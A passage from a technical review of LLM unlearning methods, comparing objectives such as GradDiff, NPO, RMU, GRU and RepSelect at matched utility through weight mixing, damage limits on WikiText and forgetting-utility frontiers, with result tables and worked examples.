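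Comparing methods at matched utility doesn't account for ease of tuning, because each method is evaluated at a suitable setting however hard that setting was to find. It also doesn't explain why a method wins, as when JensUn beat RMU at nearly equal retained accuracy in the Challenger sweep. If JensUn's loss spreads forgetting further at equal strength, the strong form of the strength hypothesis is false. If JensUn only moves the model further on the forget questions for each point of accuracy lost, the hypothesis could still be true, and JensUn is still the better choice for anyone who has to release the model.

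## Matching utility after training by mixing weights

Wang and colleagues match utility by blending the original and unlearned weights, a method they call Unlearning with Control. They scored six objectives on both the trained text and paraphrases, so their results are direct evidence on whether the objective itself affects how broadly unlearning generalizes.

### Extraction strength

The procedure uses extraction strength to measure both forgetting and retention. The tester gives the model a question and the first $k$ tokens of the correct answer, then lets it continue, always taking the most probable next token. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ at which the model completes the rest of the answer exactly. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens,

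$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k^*}{|y|}$$

Suppose the answer is "The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff", which is eight tokens if each word counts as one. The original model gives this answer from the question alone, so $k^*=0$ and its score is 1. An unlearned model still gets the number wrong when given "The shuttle broke apart", but it finishes the sentence correctly when also given "73". Its $k^*$ is therefore 5, and its score is $1-5/8=0.375$.

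By then the tester has revealed the fact, and the remaining 0.375 reflects only an ability to finish a familiar phrase. A model that retains the fact but would have continued "after 73 seconds" gets the same score because its wording doesn't match. Extraction strength therefore measures how well a model has memorized a particular wording, which is related to retaining the fact but not the same.

Wang and colleagues chose this score after comparing five metrics under four kinds of attack. They used jailbreak prompts, read answers out of the middle layers, fine-tuned the models briefly on the forget set, and replaced 5% of the tokens in the target texts with random ones. They reasoned that an attack may change a good metric's values but should not change how it ranks the models, so they looked for a strong linear correlation between scores before and after the attack. Extraction strength was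 the most robust, especially against fine-tuning and reading from the middle layers.

Dorna and colleagues used a different method to test 12 metrics and also ranked extraction strength first. They trained 30 models on the relevant facts and 30 without them. In 92% of pairs, the model that had learned the facts scored higher on extraction strength. The truth ratio did slightly better, at 95%, but was much less reliable when they retrained the unlearned models on the forget set.

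### Finding the mixing factor

After unlearning, Wang and colleagues average the original weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_{\text{unl}}$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unl}}$$

The mixing factor $\alpha$ runs from 0, the original model, to 1, the unlearned one. They look for the largest value at which the blend keeps more than a set share $\tau$ of the original extraction strength on retained data:

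$$\alpha^*=\max\left\{\alpha\;:\;\text{ES}_R(\theta_\alpha)>\tau\,\text{ES}_R(\theta_{\text{ref}})\right\}$$

They then compare the blends' extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better. They set $\tau$ to 0.95 for Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B scored 0.828 on retained data before unlearning, so each of its blends should keep at least 0.745. The retain score comes from 400 questions that no method used in training, which avoids rewarding a model for simply learning its retain examples.

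Retained performance falls fairly steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so a binary search can find the right value to within 1/128 in seven rounds. The search starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by half the remaining interval, depending on whether the blend passes.

Mixing weights changes a model's behavior more gradually than retuning does. It also takes less compute, because each attempt requires new evaluations but no new training run. The same procedure works for any objective, whereas retuning involves different settings for each one.

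### Results on paraphrases

Wang and colleagues removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU from both models. They compared gradient ascent, GradDiff, gradient ascent with a KL retain term (GA+KL), NPO with the same KL term, refusal training and RMU. For the three objectives with an adjustable retain weight, they tried eight values from 1 to 100 and chose 2 for GradDiff, 10 for GA+KL and 20 for NPO.

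They scored each blend on the original answers and on TOFU's paraphrases. The table gives extraction strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B after mixing.

| Objective | 5%: exact text | 5%: paraphrases | 10%: exact text | 10%: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.774 | 0.413 | 0.831 | 0.310 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.703 | 0.477 | 0.492 | 0.242 |
| GradDiff | 0.339 | 0.317 | 0.098 | 0.120 |
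| GA+KL | 0.095 | 0.152 | 0.279 | 0.124 |
| NPO | 0.110 | 0.278 | 0.370 | 0.124 |
| Refusal training | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0.740 | 0.344 |
| RMU | 0.403 | 0.388 | 0.753 | 0.320 |

The paraphrase scores start much lower because the model never memorized the reworded answers. If they fall further, the model may have lost the fact, or it may only word the answer differently now.

At 10%, GradDiff, GA+KL and NPO are nearly tied on paraphrases, although NPO's score on exact text is almost four times GradDiff's. Their scores on the exact text of the retained data are within 0.001 of each other. At equal utility loss, these three objectives therefore produced equally broad forgetting, as the strong form of the strength hypothesis predicts. Testing only the trained wording would have shown a large advantage for GradDiff.

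Matching on the forget set instead would give a different answer. NPO removed 55% of the original score on exact text and 60% on paraphrases, while GradDiff removed 88% and 61%. When the trained answers are suppressed equally, NPO's forgetting seems to spread further, but the model loses more utility.

The 5% results, by contrast, are evidence against the strong form, which predicts no gap in paraphrase forgetting when utility and exact forgetting are matched. GA+KL and NPO had equal retained scores and similar scores on exact text (0.095 and 0.110), but GA+KL removed 63% of the paraphrase score and NPO only 33%. The two objectives share a retain term, so the gap must come from the forget term or the different retain weights.

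The advantage does not replicate well. GA+KL also beat NPO on paraphrases when Llama-2-7B had to forget 1% of the authors, by 0.091 to 0.170, but the two tied at 10%. On Phi-1.5, NPO led at 1% and 5% and GA+KL led at 10%, with small gaps of 0.01 to 0.04. Wang and colleagues report single runs, so we can't tell how much of this is chance.

Phi-1.5 is a more robust exception, because GradDiff's advantage at 5% holds at each of the four retain weights from 1 to 7. The model's paraphrase score was 0.237 before unlearning. GradDiff cut it to between 0 and 0.083, while GA+KL left it between 0.170 and 0.235 and NPO between 0.190 and 0.223. The advantage was less clear at 1% and 10%, however, and Phi-1.5 had memorized so little of the paraphrased text that these scores leave little room for comparison.

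### Too hard and too little

Wang and colleagues conclude that the field has underrated objectives based on gradient ascent, such as GA+KL and GradDiff, which are both older than NPO. With a well-chosen retain weight, GA+KL had the lowest scores of all six objectives on Llama-2-7B at 5%, on both exact text and paraphrases, and GradDiff had the lowest at 10%.

They attribute the weak results of plain gradient ascent to excessive unlearning. Before mixing, its extraction strength was practically zero on both retained and forgotten data. At 5% on Llama-2-7B, the score on the forget set reached zero early in the run, but the loss kept falling and the damage kept growing. Mixing the weights enough to recover 90% of the model's retained score also restored almost everything it had forgotten, and its score on exact text ended at 0.703, against 0.774 originally.

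They reach the opposite diagnosis for NPO. The average weight on its gradient fell close to zero soon after the first pass through the data, and the scores barely changed afterward. At 5%, the model still memorized some of the forget set, with an extraction strength of 0.089 before mixing.

That run had already lowered the retained score from 0.828 to 0.499, so "too little" is an odd description of it, and pushing harder would have done more damage. Protecting retained knowledge better helped much more. Raising the retain weight from 1 to 20 lowered NPO's calibrated score on exact text from 0.606 to 0.110.

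In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues tried 21 combinations of RMU's layer and steering coefficient, both of which the Challenger sweep had kept fixed. At 5% on Llama-2-7B, the best usable combination lowered the paraphrase score only from 0.413 to 0.362, and at 10% the best reached 0.219, well above the 0.12 of the three leading objectives. A poor choice of layer or coefficient is therefore unlikely to be RMU's only problem. However, the RMU runs reported without mixing had destroyed the model, as gradient ascent had, so excessive strength could still explain much of the result.

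### Settings still matter after mixing

Mixing should make a comparison depend less on how hard each model was trained. Wang and colleagues calibrated every run in the same way, so their tuning results can test this. The next table gives paraphrase scores on Llama-2-7B at the chosen retain weight, followed by the lowest and highest scores across all eight weights.

| Objective | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
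| GradDiff | 0.186 (0.000–0.389) | 0.317 (0.218–0.413) | 0.120 (0.112–0.309) |
| GA+KL | 0.091 (0.000–0.260) | 0.152 (0.152–0.403) | 0.124 (0.124–0.255) |
| NPO | 0.170 (0.167–0.369) | 0.278 (0.209–0.384) | 0.124 (0.124–0.324) |

The range for GA+KL at 5% leaves out a score of 0.789, which is probably an error because it is nearly double the score before unlearning.

In every cell, the retain weight affects the result more than the choice among these three objectives does at the selected weights. At 10%, the best scores are nearly equal, so the tie is not due to the particular weights chosen. The gap between GA+KL and NPO at 5% depends more on the weights. NPO with a weight of 50 would have scored 0.209, cutting the gap by more than half, and GA+KL with a weight of 20 would have scored 0.388 and done worse than NPO.

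The number of passes through the forget set matters even more. These are the calibrated scores for GA+KL on Llama-2-7B at 5%:

| Passes | Retained, exact text | Forget set, exact text | Forget set, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.581 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.740 | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| 5 (standard) | 0.721 | 0.095 | 0.152 |

Stopping after two passes gave better forgetting and better retention on exact text than stopping after five. With the same objective and calibration, GA+KL scores much worse than NPO's 0.278 on paraphrases after one pass and much better after two.

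This happens because mixing follows a straight line between the original and final weights instead of retracing the curved path that training took. Suppose that the first part of a run removes 10 units of knowledge and does 2 units of damage, and the rest does 8 more units of damage without removing anything. Suppose also that forgetting and damage both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and that the limit is 1 unit of damage. Stopping early and mixing with $\alpha=0.5$ removes 5 units of knowledge, while training to the end and mixing with $\alpha=0.1$ removes only 1. Mixing scales down the whole movement of the weights, including the useful part, so it can't undo only the harmful steps.

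Mixing can't fix a run that is too weak, because it can only move a model back toward the original. With GA+KL at a learning rate of 0.0000001, a hundredth of the usual rate, Llama-2-7B kept all of its retained score on exact text at 5% and forgot nothing. It passed the calibration test easily, but comparing it with a model at 90% doesn't show which objective is better.

The procedure therefore compares the trained models fairly, but how fairly it compares the objectives depends on the choice of runs. For example, plain gradient ascent looks worse than it might have with fewer steps.

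### What a mixed model represents

Nobody trained the blended model directly, so its behavior may reflect averaging more than the objective. This matters less if developers intend to release blended models, because the comparison is then between complete recipes, each consisting of an objective followed by mixing, and the scores measure what users would get. Wang and colleagues do suggest mixing as a practical technique, since it can make even plain gradient ascent usable.

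Comparisons made after mixing weights are less informative about an objective that developers would use without mixing. NPO's fading gradient and gradient ascent's early stopping both limit damage during training. If mixing then limits the damage again, the result may not show how either objective would have performed at the same utility loss without mixing.

Blending may also make forgetting easier to reverse. With $\alpha=0.5$, every weight ends up half as far from its original value. Rounding the weights to four bits would return more of them to their values before unlearning, so quantization should be more likely to restore forgotten knowledge in a calibrated model than in the model that came out of training.

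### How equal the matched scores are

The calibration often misses its target. The published search procedure returns the last mixing factor it tested, even if that factor failed. On Llama-2-7B, 13 of the 36 calibrated retain scores fall below 90% of the original.

The calibrated models differ most in their paraphrase scores. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.530 on paraphrases of retained answers. At 5%, the six calibrated models ranged from 0.403 for gradient ascent to 0.493 for RMU (76% to 93% of the original). Gradient ascent's score may be a mistake, because its entry for paraphrases of forgotten answers, 0.477, is higher than before unlearning. If the two entries were swapped, the retained scores range only from 90% to 93%. But the 1% results have a similar spread, from 77% for RMU to 94% for gradient ascent, and no suspicious entries.

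Differences of this size can change a ranking. Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% comparison with the models required to keep only 60% of their retained score. Between that level and 90%, each additional 0.01 of retained paraphrase score came with a forget-set score about 0.005 to 0.017 higher for GradDiff, GA+KL, refusal training and RMU. In the three-way tie at 10%, NPO retained 0.510 on paraphrases and GradDiff 0.478. If the same rates hold there, lowering NPO's retained score to GradDiff's would reduce NPO's forget score by roughly 0.02 to 0.05 and give NPO a small lead.

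The exact-text and paraphrase scores in each result may describe different models. In one RMU run, the calibrated exact-text score on retained data was 89% of the original, while both paraphrase scores were zero. A single blend is very unlikely to produce that combination, so Wang and colleagues probably calibrated exact text and paraphrases separately. If so, each row of the results table combines two blends of the same run, and the contrast between exact text and paraphrases is less direct than it looks.

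The conclusion can also depend on the level chosen for matching. In Wang and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-7B, the ranking on exact text changed with the share of the retained score that models had to keep, although the paper reports that it stayed the same at 40%, 60% and 90%. Gradient ascent ranked third of six at 40% and 60%, with scores of 0.122 and 0.158, but last at 90%, with 0.701. NPO rose from fourth to second. Its forget score fell from 0.281 to 0.116 as the required retention rose, although blending in more of the original model should have raised it. The NPO figures at the different levels may therefore come from different training runs.

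### Relying on one score

Dorna and colleagues rank extraction strength first among metrics, but they criticize the procedure for using it alone. They point out that no one has shown the metric captures every aspect of unlearning. It doesn't penalize a model for making an answer far less likely than a model that never saw it would, which can reveal that the answer was once in the training data. It also doesn't measure whether the model still writes fluent responses to questions about the forgotten topic.

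Leaving out fluency could matter a lot when comparing objectives. A blended model could score well on retained answers and still write much worse responses than the original model, as SimNPO did on the historical facts. And when a model answers a paraphrase with gibberish, its extraction strength falls just as it would if the fact were gone.

Dorna and colleagues also object that the procedure doesn't settle how to select models. Wang and colleagues used extraction strength both to choose settings and to rank the tuned methods, and it is unclear whether these two steps should use different metrics. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark, which combines ten metrics, has the same weaknesses to a smaller degree.

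### GRU at three levels of retention

Two members of the same team also worked on a later paper that used weight mixing to test a change in how training combines the gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, start with an ordinary unlearning objective and remove the part of its gradient that would raise the retain loss. Let $g_U$ be the gradient of the unlearning objective and $g_R$ that of the retain loss. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the first worsens the second, and GRU replaces $g_U$ with

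$$\tilde g_U=g_U-\frac{g_U\cdot g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R$$

The new gradient is at right angles to $g_R$, so a small enough step leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. When the dot product is positive, GRU does not change the gradient. It also averages $g_R$ over recent batches to reduce noise and limits the length of the final gradient.

They trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU with gradient ascent and NPO, with and without GRU, and mixed each trained model's weights with the original model's until the mixture kept 85%, 90% or 95% of the original's model utility. The table gives the logarithm of forget quality. A model that never saw the forgotten authors scores 0, and lower values are worse. Each cell gives the result for removing 5% of the authors, followed by the result for removing 10%.

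| Utility kept | Gradient ascent | With GRU | NPO | With GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (100%) | −28.8 / −40.5 | – | −28.8 / −40.5 | – |
| 85% | −22.0 / −35.3 | −8.6 / −20.8 | −15.7 / −31.9 | −9.5 / −15.2 |
| 90% | −28.1 / −36.8 | −15.2 / −28.8 | −20.1 / −35.3 | −12.9 / −18.2 |
| 95% | −28.1 / −39.8 | −18.8 / −33.9 | −25.0 / −38.2 | −14.0 / −20.8 |

Using several levels is better than using a single threshold because it shows whether an advantage persists as the damage limit tightens. GRU's advantage persists for both objectives and both sizes of forget set. At the 95% level, plain gradient ascent had hardly unlearned anything, while gradient ascent with GRU still made clear progress.

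The comparison between the two objectives is less stable. Without GRU, NPO beat gradient ascent at every level. With GRU, NPO still led everywhere except at the 85% level when removing 5% of the authors, where gradient ascent was slightly ahead. Adding GRU to gradient ascent improved its score there by 13.4, about twice the gap between the two objectives without GRU.

However, GRU's advantage over the plain versions doesn't come only from its gradient rule, because GRU uses retain data at every step, whereas plain gradient ascent and plain NPO have no retain term. GradDiff would be a fairer comparison for gradient ascent with GRU. Before mixing, at 5%, GradDiff had a forget quality of −6.6 and a model utility of 0.41, against −5.1 and 0.36 for gradient ascent with GRU, so GRU forgot a little more and retained a little less. At 10%, the gap in forget quality was much larger, at −50.3 for GradDiff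 against −11.4 for gradient ascent with GRU, with model utilities of 0.30 and 0.25. Wang and colleagues did not report calibrated scores for GradDiff, and forget quality doesn't directly measure how broadly forgetting extends to new phrasings.

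## Matching utility during training with a damage limit

Researchers can also match utility by controlling damage while the models train. They set a limit on damage to general text, stop or reject any run that crosses it, and search each method's settings for the run that forgets most within the limit. With $h$ for the settings, $F$ for the target knowledge left in the model and $D$ for the damage, they look for

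$$h^*=\arg\min_h F(\theta_h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\theta_h)\le d$$

With a damage limit, each model in the comparison comes directly from training rather than from blending. Runs don't have to reach an exact level of retained performance, which Wang and colleagues found difficult when they retuned settings. But runs can end with different amounts of damage below the limit, and every method needs its own search for settings.

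### Damage on WikiText

WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and unlearning a few facts should hardly change a model's predictions on it. The usual damage measure is the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over $N$ positions in the text:

$$D(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x_{<t})\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

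Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $v$ runs over every token the model could predict next. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) computed this quantity on 128 passages and set the limit at 0.01.

Suppose the original model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, and the unlearned model gives them 43% and 57%. The divergence at that position is $0.5\log(0.5/0.43)+0.5\log(0.5/0.57)\approx0.01$, so a shift of this size at every position would just reach the limit. The average divergence would be the same if 99 of every 100 positions did not change and the probability of a word at the remaining position fell from 100% to 37%. The limit therefore caps total damage but allows it to be concentrated at a few positions.

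People who compress models use the same measure. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, reports typical values of 0.01 to 0.03 for a common 4-bit format on Wikipedia text. A limit of 0.01 is therefore strict, since it allows no more change than many users accept from compression.

Some studies instead limit the rise in prediction loss. That loss depends only on the word that came next, so improvements at some positions can offset damage at others, whereas KL divergence counts any change as damage. Sondej and colleagues preferred KL divergence because it was less noisy and rose almost steadily during unlearning.

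Limiting damage on one kind of text can still allow damage elsewhere. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) trained already unlearned models to forget more, using KL divergence on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, as a safeguard. At 1 billion parameters, three of 14 methods still ended with MMLU scores between 26% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The problem nearly disappeared in models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

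### Enforcing the limit

Three studies have compared unlearning methods under damage limits. Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang worked on all three, and each study proposes one of the methods it compares, so the studies don't independently confirm one another.

The first tested MUDMAN, which Sondej and colleagues introduced in their progress report on selective unlearning. MUDMAN changes a weight only where the forget gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign, so that a step toward forgetting should not harm retained knowledge. The second, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), removes the most common directions from a model's activations and gradients before computing each update. The third, RepSelect, develops the same idea further.

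| | MUDMAN | CIR | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage measure | Loss on retain text | Loss on WikiText | KL divergence on WikiText |
| Limit | Rise of 0.05 | Rise of 0.1% (3% for rivals) | 0.01 |
| At the limit | Pause unlearning and repair; reject the run at 0.1 | Stop | Score the last checkpoint within the limit |
| Search per method | 300 trials | 5 unlearning rates | 30 trials |

The MUDMAN figures come from its main test, which removed biology knowledge from Llama-3.2-1B. Every trial used the same number of forward and backward passes, so the methods had roughly equal compute. The search tuned only the unlearning and retaining rates. MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, by 40%.

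Smaller experiments from the same project compared loss functions, with a separate hyperparameter search for each variant. A loss that lowers the raw score of the unwanted token sometimes beat gradient ascent, but gradient ascent did much better on examples of cruelty toward animals. The ranking of the two losses therefore depended on the data, even after extensive tuning.

CIR's limit, a 0.1% rise in WikiText loss, was far stricter. If the loss starts at 2, it can rise by only 0.002. Sondej and Yang compared CIR with GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's activations on forget texts away from their original direction. For each method, they chose by hand the highest retain learning rate that seemed safe, kept it fixed, and tried five unlearning rates.

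At the 0.1% limit, neither rival lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge by more than one percentage point. Sondej and Yang therefore raised the rivals' limit to 3% and retuned them. When accuracy was measured after relearning, CIR had still reduced it 80 times as much as the best rival on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

Those ratios are fragile because the rivals' reductions were small. If a rival's reduction grows from half a point to one point, the ratio halves. An earlier abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* gave ratios of 30 and 6 for the same two subjects. The final scores also come from only about 22 biology questions and 33 cybersecurity questions.

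RepSelect's comparison is the broadest of the three, covering three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters and five data sets: biology, cybersecurity, famous people, animal abuse and sycophancy. RepSelect was tested against GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. The comparison, which included two variants of RepSelect, took 120 searches and 945 hours of GPU time.

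The main score is the average probability per token that the model gives to the unwanted answer after relearning. For biology on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect, so RepSelect's reduction was 6.5 times NPO's. Across the 15 combinations of model and data set, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best rival, with a median of 10. Better retain data can't explain this lead, because only the rivals trained on retain sets closely matched to the forget sets.

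The ranking can also depend on what happens when a run reaches the damage limit. Ending the run at the first crossing penalizes a method that does damage early and repairs it later, even if its final model would have met the limit. MUDMAN's rule gives such a method time to recover, but repairing damage by training on the retain set can also undo the forgetting, as Sondej and Yang saw happen abruptly in one Circuit Breakers run.

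### Separating the loss from the update

RepSelect's lead is weak evidence about loss functions, because its forget loss is plain gradient ascent. RepSelect computes the gradient over the whole forget set and finds the 512 directions in which that gradient is strongest. It then multiplies the part along direction $i$ by $(\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i)^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that direction and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest of the 512. The ratio is squared because RepSelect applies the filter twice, once on the input side of each weight matrix and once on the output side. The part along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest therefore shrinks to a hundredth of its size. RepSelect then updates the model with a single step along the filtered gradient.

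The strongest directions tend to carry content that the forget set shares with harmless text. In the biology data, they correspond to words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and even to "the" and "in". Changing these directions damages much else in the model.

Sondej and colleagues also ran gradient ascent without the filter, searching directly for a strength that fit within the KL limit, but this failed to unlearn. The loss and the damage limit were unchanged, so the different outcome came from the filter, much as it came from MAST's choice of weights in the earlier experiment with mathematics models. The strong form of the strength hypothesis is about the loss function, so this result neither supports nor refutes it.

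Another of their variants kept the filter but replaced gradient ascent with the NPO loss and trained for several passes. It did no better overall than the single step. This fits the idea that the loss function matters little, although the number of passes also changed.

CIR's development experiments test the loss more directly. Sondej and Yang removed cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B with a 0.5% damage limit and no retain training. They compared the Circuit Breakers loss with their own, which targets the output of each layer's MLP, the part of the layer thought to store most facts. The table gives accuracy after relearning for each range of layers, where lower is better.

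| Method | Layers 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers loss | 55.2% | 57.2% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Circuit Breakers loss with CIR | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| MLP loss with CIR | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

Adding the CIR filter lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points, and changing the loss lowered it by a further 4 to 10. On average, the two changes helped about equally. The damage limit was the same throughout, so this is evidence against the strong form. The evidence is limited because Sondej and Yang used the experiment to design their method, and because the scores combine breadth with resistance to relearning.

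They also noticed that losses on the model's final output could stop the model from producing a hazardous answer, but it still recognized the answer among multiple-choice options. Losses on internal activations removed both abilities. If that contrast holds at equal damage, the objective determines in this case whether forgetting extends to a new format.

### The median trial

RepSelect's main results average each method's ten best trials out of 30, chosen by the same score that the paper reports. Choosing the best trials this way inflates every method's score, especially if its results vary a lot. Sondej and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using each search's median trial. The other methods then hardly unlearned in most combinations of model and data set, while RepSelect kept most of its advantage.

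Under a strict limit, the established objectives seem to work only within a narrow range of settings. If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the run may cross the limit during its first pass, before there is a useful checkpoint to score.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found similar sensitivity in models that handle both images and text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, gradient ascent with a KL retain term appeared to do nothing, and RMU clearly beat it. At 0.00005, gradient ascent with the KL term beat RMU by a wide margin. After a separate hyperparameter search for each method, GradDiff had the best overall balance of forgetting and retention.

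The median trial also depends on the ranges searched. Widening a range to include more useless values makes the median worse, even though the objective is the same. RepSelect's learning rate ranged from 0.005 to 0.5 for two of the models, but from 0.5 to 50 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose architecture needs much larger steps. With the lower range, RepSelect's median trial on that model might have been as poor as the other methods'. The other methods kept the same ranges for all three models. That may be reasonable, because they used AdamW, which adjusts for the size of the gradient, and RepSelect used plain gradient descent.

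The search ranges for some rival methods may have been too narrow. SimNPO's learning rate was capped at 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas its strongest runs in the experiments of Singh and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Those runs had no comparable damage limit, so higher rates might not have helped here. SimNPO also had four settings to tune and RepSelect only two, so 30 trials covered RepSelect's search space more densely. But GradDiff also had only two and still did far worse than RepSelect.

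Sondej and colleagues also tested a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, but they reused the settings they had found for ordinary NPO instead of running a new search. The modified version left the biology score at 15.6%, worse than ordinary NPO's 14.8%. Given how much NPO depends on its settings, this is weak evidence against the modified version.

### Tighter and looser limits

A very strict damage limit may favor selective methods. If most objectives have caused little forgetting by the time they reach it, the comparison mainly measures which method does the least damage early in unlearning. Sondej and colleagues reply that every method eventually crosses the limit, so none is cut off before it has converged. This addresses whether the runs were long enough, but a looser limit, which might suit an organization willing to accept more damage, could still produce a different ranking.

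In the biology experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the KL limit ranged from 0.003 to 0.3. RepSelect had the lowest score after relearning at every limit. Its score fell from 7.7% at the strictest limit to 0.5% at the loosest, while every rival stayed above 11%. RepSelect at the strictest limit therefore beat every rival at the loosest.

However, each method kept the settings that had worked best at a limit of 0.01 and only trained for longer, up to 100 passes. Those settings may work poorly at a looser limit, so a new search at 0.1 or 0.3 could have improved the competing methods' scores.

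At the looser limits, models with equal KL divergence also no longer had equal utility. The original model scored 71.3% on MMLU in this test, and the rivals scored between 68% and 72% at every limit, but RepSelect scored 61.4% at a limit of 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. A comparison matched on MMLU would exclude those two runs, but RepSelect would still lead, because its MMLU score was between 68.7% and 70.4% at limits up to 0.03.

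CIR offers less evidence on this point, because Sondej and Yang varied the limit only for their own method. Allowing 1% damage instead of 0.1% improved its results after relearning only slightly. They also found in 50 unlearning runs that relearning could reverse the forgetting that occurred after damage passed 0.1%, while earlier forgetting lasted.

This is a good reason to use a strict limit when forgetting has to survive further training, but a weaker one when the question is how broadly forgetting generalizes. Forgetting that further training could reverse may still extend to every new phrasing if nobody retrains the model.

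### Before and after relearning

All three studies rank methods by scores taken after relearning. Testers briefly retrain the unlearned model on related material, then measure what has returned. A method scores low only if its forgetting is both broad and durable, so it can rank poorly for lacking either.

In RepSelect's biology and cybersecurity data, the forget set contains three short statements of each fact and the test asks for the fact in a question, so the scores test whether forgetting carries over from statements to questions. For animal abuse and sycophancy, the test uses entirely new prompts to measure whether the model loses a general tendency, which is different from forgetting one fact under many phrasings.

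The next table gives the probability per token of the unwanted answer before relearning.

| Method | Llama, biology | Llama, animal abuse | Qwen, biology | Qwen, animal abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0% | 15.6% | 6.7% | 12.8% |
| RepSelect | 1.7% | 12.8% | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| GradDiff | 14.4% | 15.4% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| NPO | 13.6% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 12.1% |
| SimNPO | 16.0% | 15.6% | 6.7% | 12.6% |
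| RMU | 15.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| UNDIAL | 14.0% | 15.6% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

On biology, RepSelect was already far ahead, so its advantage there isn't only durability. On Llama, the five established objectives ranged only from 13.6% to 16.0%. With damage held this low, none of them caused much forgetting. This fits the weak form of the strength hypothesis, that large published gaps between such objectives may depend on runs that did far more damage.

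The order changed on animal abuse, where NPO was slightly ahead of RepSelect on Llama and RMU was well ahead of it on Qwen. RepSelect took the lead only after relearning. The search chose every method's settings by the score after relearning, so the other methods might have done even better before relearning with settings chosen for immediate forgetting. In early experiments, Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs produced more forgetting at first but less resistance to relearning, so the two goals can favor different settings.

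Their test with examples in the prompt shows how much the choice of score matters. They ran a new search of five trials per method, minimizing what the model revealed when the prompt included five solved questions on the same subject. For biology on Llama, SimNPO scored 14.8% and NPO 51.1%, close to the original model's 51.7%. That NPO model had scored only 13.9% without the examples, so its forgetting did not extend to prompts that included them.

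NPO had done better than SimNPO in the main search, where its answers after relearning had a word overlap of 25.2% with the correct ones, compared with 28.5% for SimNPO and 28.3% for the original model. Five trials are very few for objectives with three or four settings, so luck may explain part of the reversal.

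## Comparing whole forgetting-utility curves

A damage limit compares objectives at only one level of utility loss, and a different objective may do better at another level. A forgetting-utility frontier covers every level. To build one, researchers train many models with the same objective but different settings, measure how much each has forgotten and how much utility it has kept, and discard the runs that another run beats.

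One run dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. A method's frontier is the set of its runs that none of its other runs dominate. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that users lose nothing by discarding dominated settings, because a better one is available however they weigh the two goals.

### A worked example

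Suppose researchers unlearn 100 facts with objectives A and B, using five runs per objective. They count a fact as forgotten if no paraphrase recovers it, and they report utility as a share of the original model's.

| Run (invented figures) | Facts forgotten | Utility kept | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | 99% | Yes |
| A2 | 40 | 97% | Yes |
| A3 | 60 | 90% | Yes |
| A4 | 55 | 80% | No, A3 dominates it |
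| A5 | 80 | 60% | Yes |
| B1 | 30 | 95% | Yes |
| B2 | 50 | 88% | Yes |
| B3 | 45 | 85% | No, B2 dominates it |
| B4 | 80 | 84% | Yes |
| B5 | 95 | 75% | Yes |

Each frontier is a staircase that descends to the right when forgetting is on the horizontal axis and utility is on the vertical axis. A's utility is 99% up to 20 forgotten facts, 97% up to 40, 90% up to 60 and 60% up to 80. Beyond that it falls to zero, because no run of A forgot more than 80 facts. B's utility starts lower, at 95%, but is still 84% at 80 facts and 75% at 95 facts. The curves cross at 60 facts.

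The area under a staircase condenses it into one number. Let $f_i$ and $u_i$ be the forgetting and utility of run $i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The height at forgetting level $f$ is the best utility among runs that forgot at least that much:

$$U(f)=\max\{u_i : f_i\ge f\},\qquad \text{area}=\int_0^1 U(f)\,df$$

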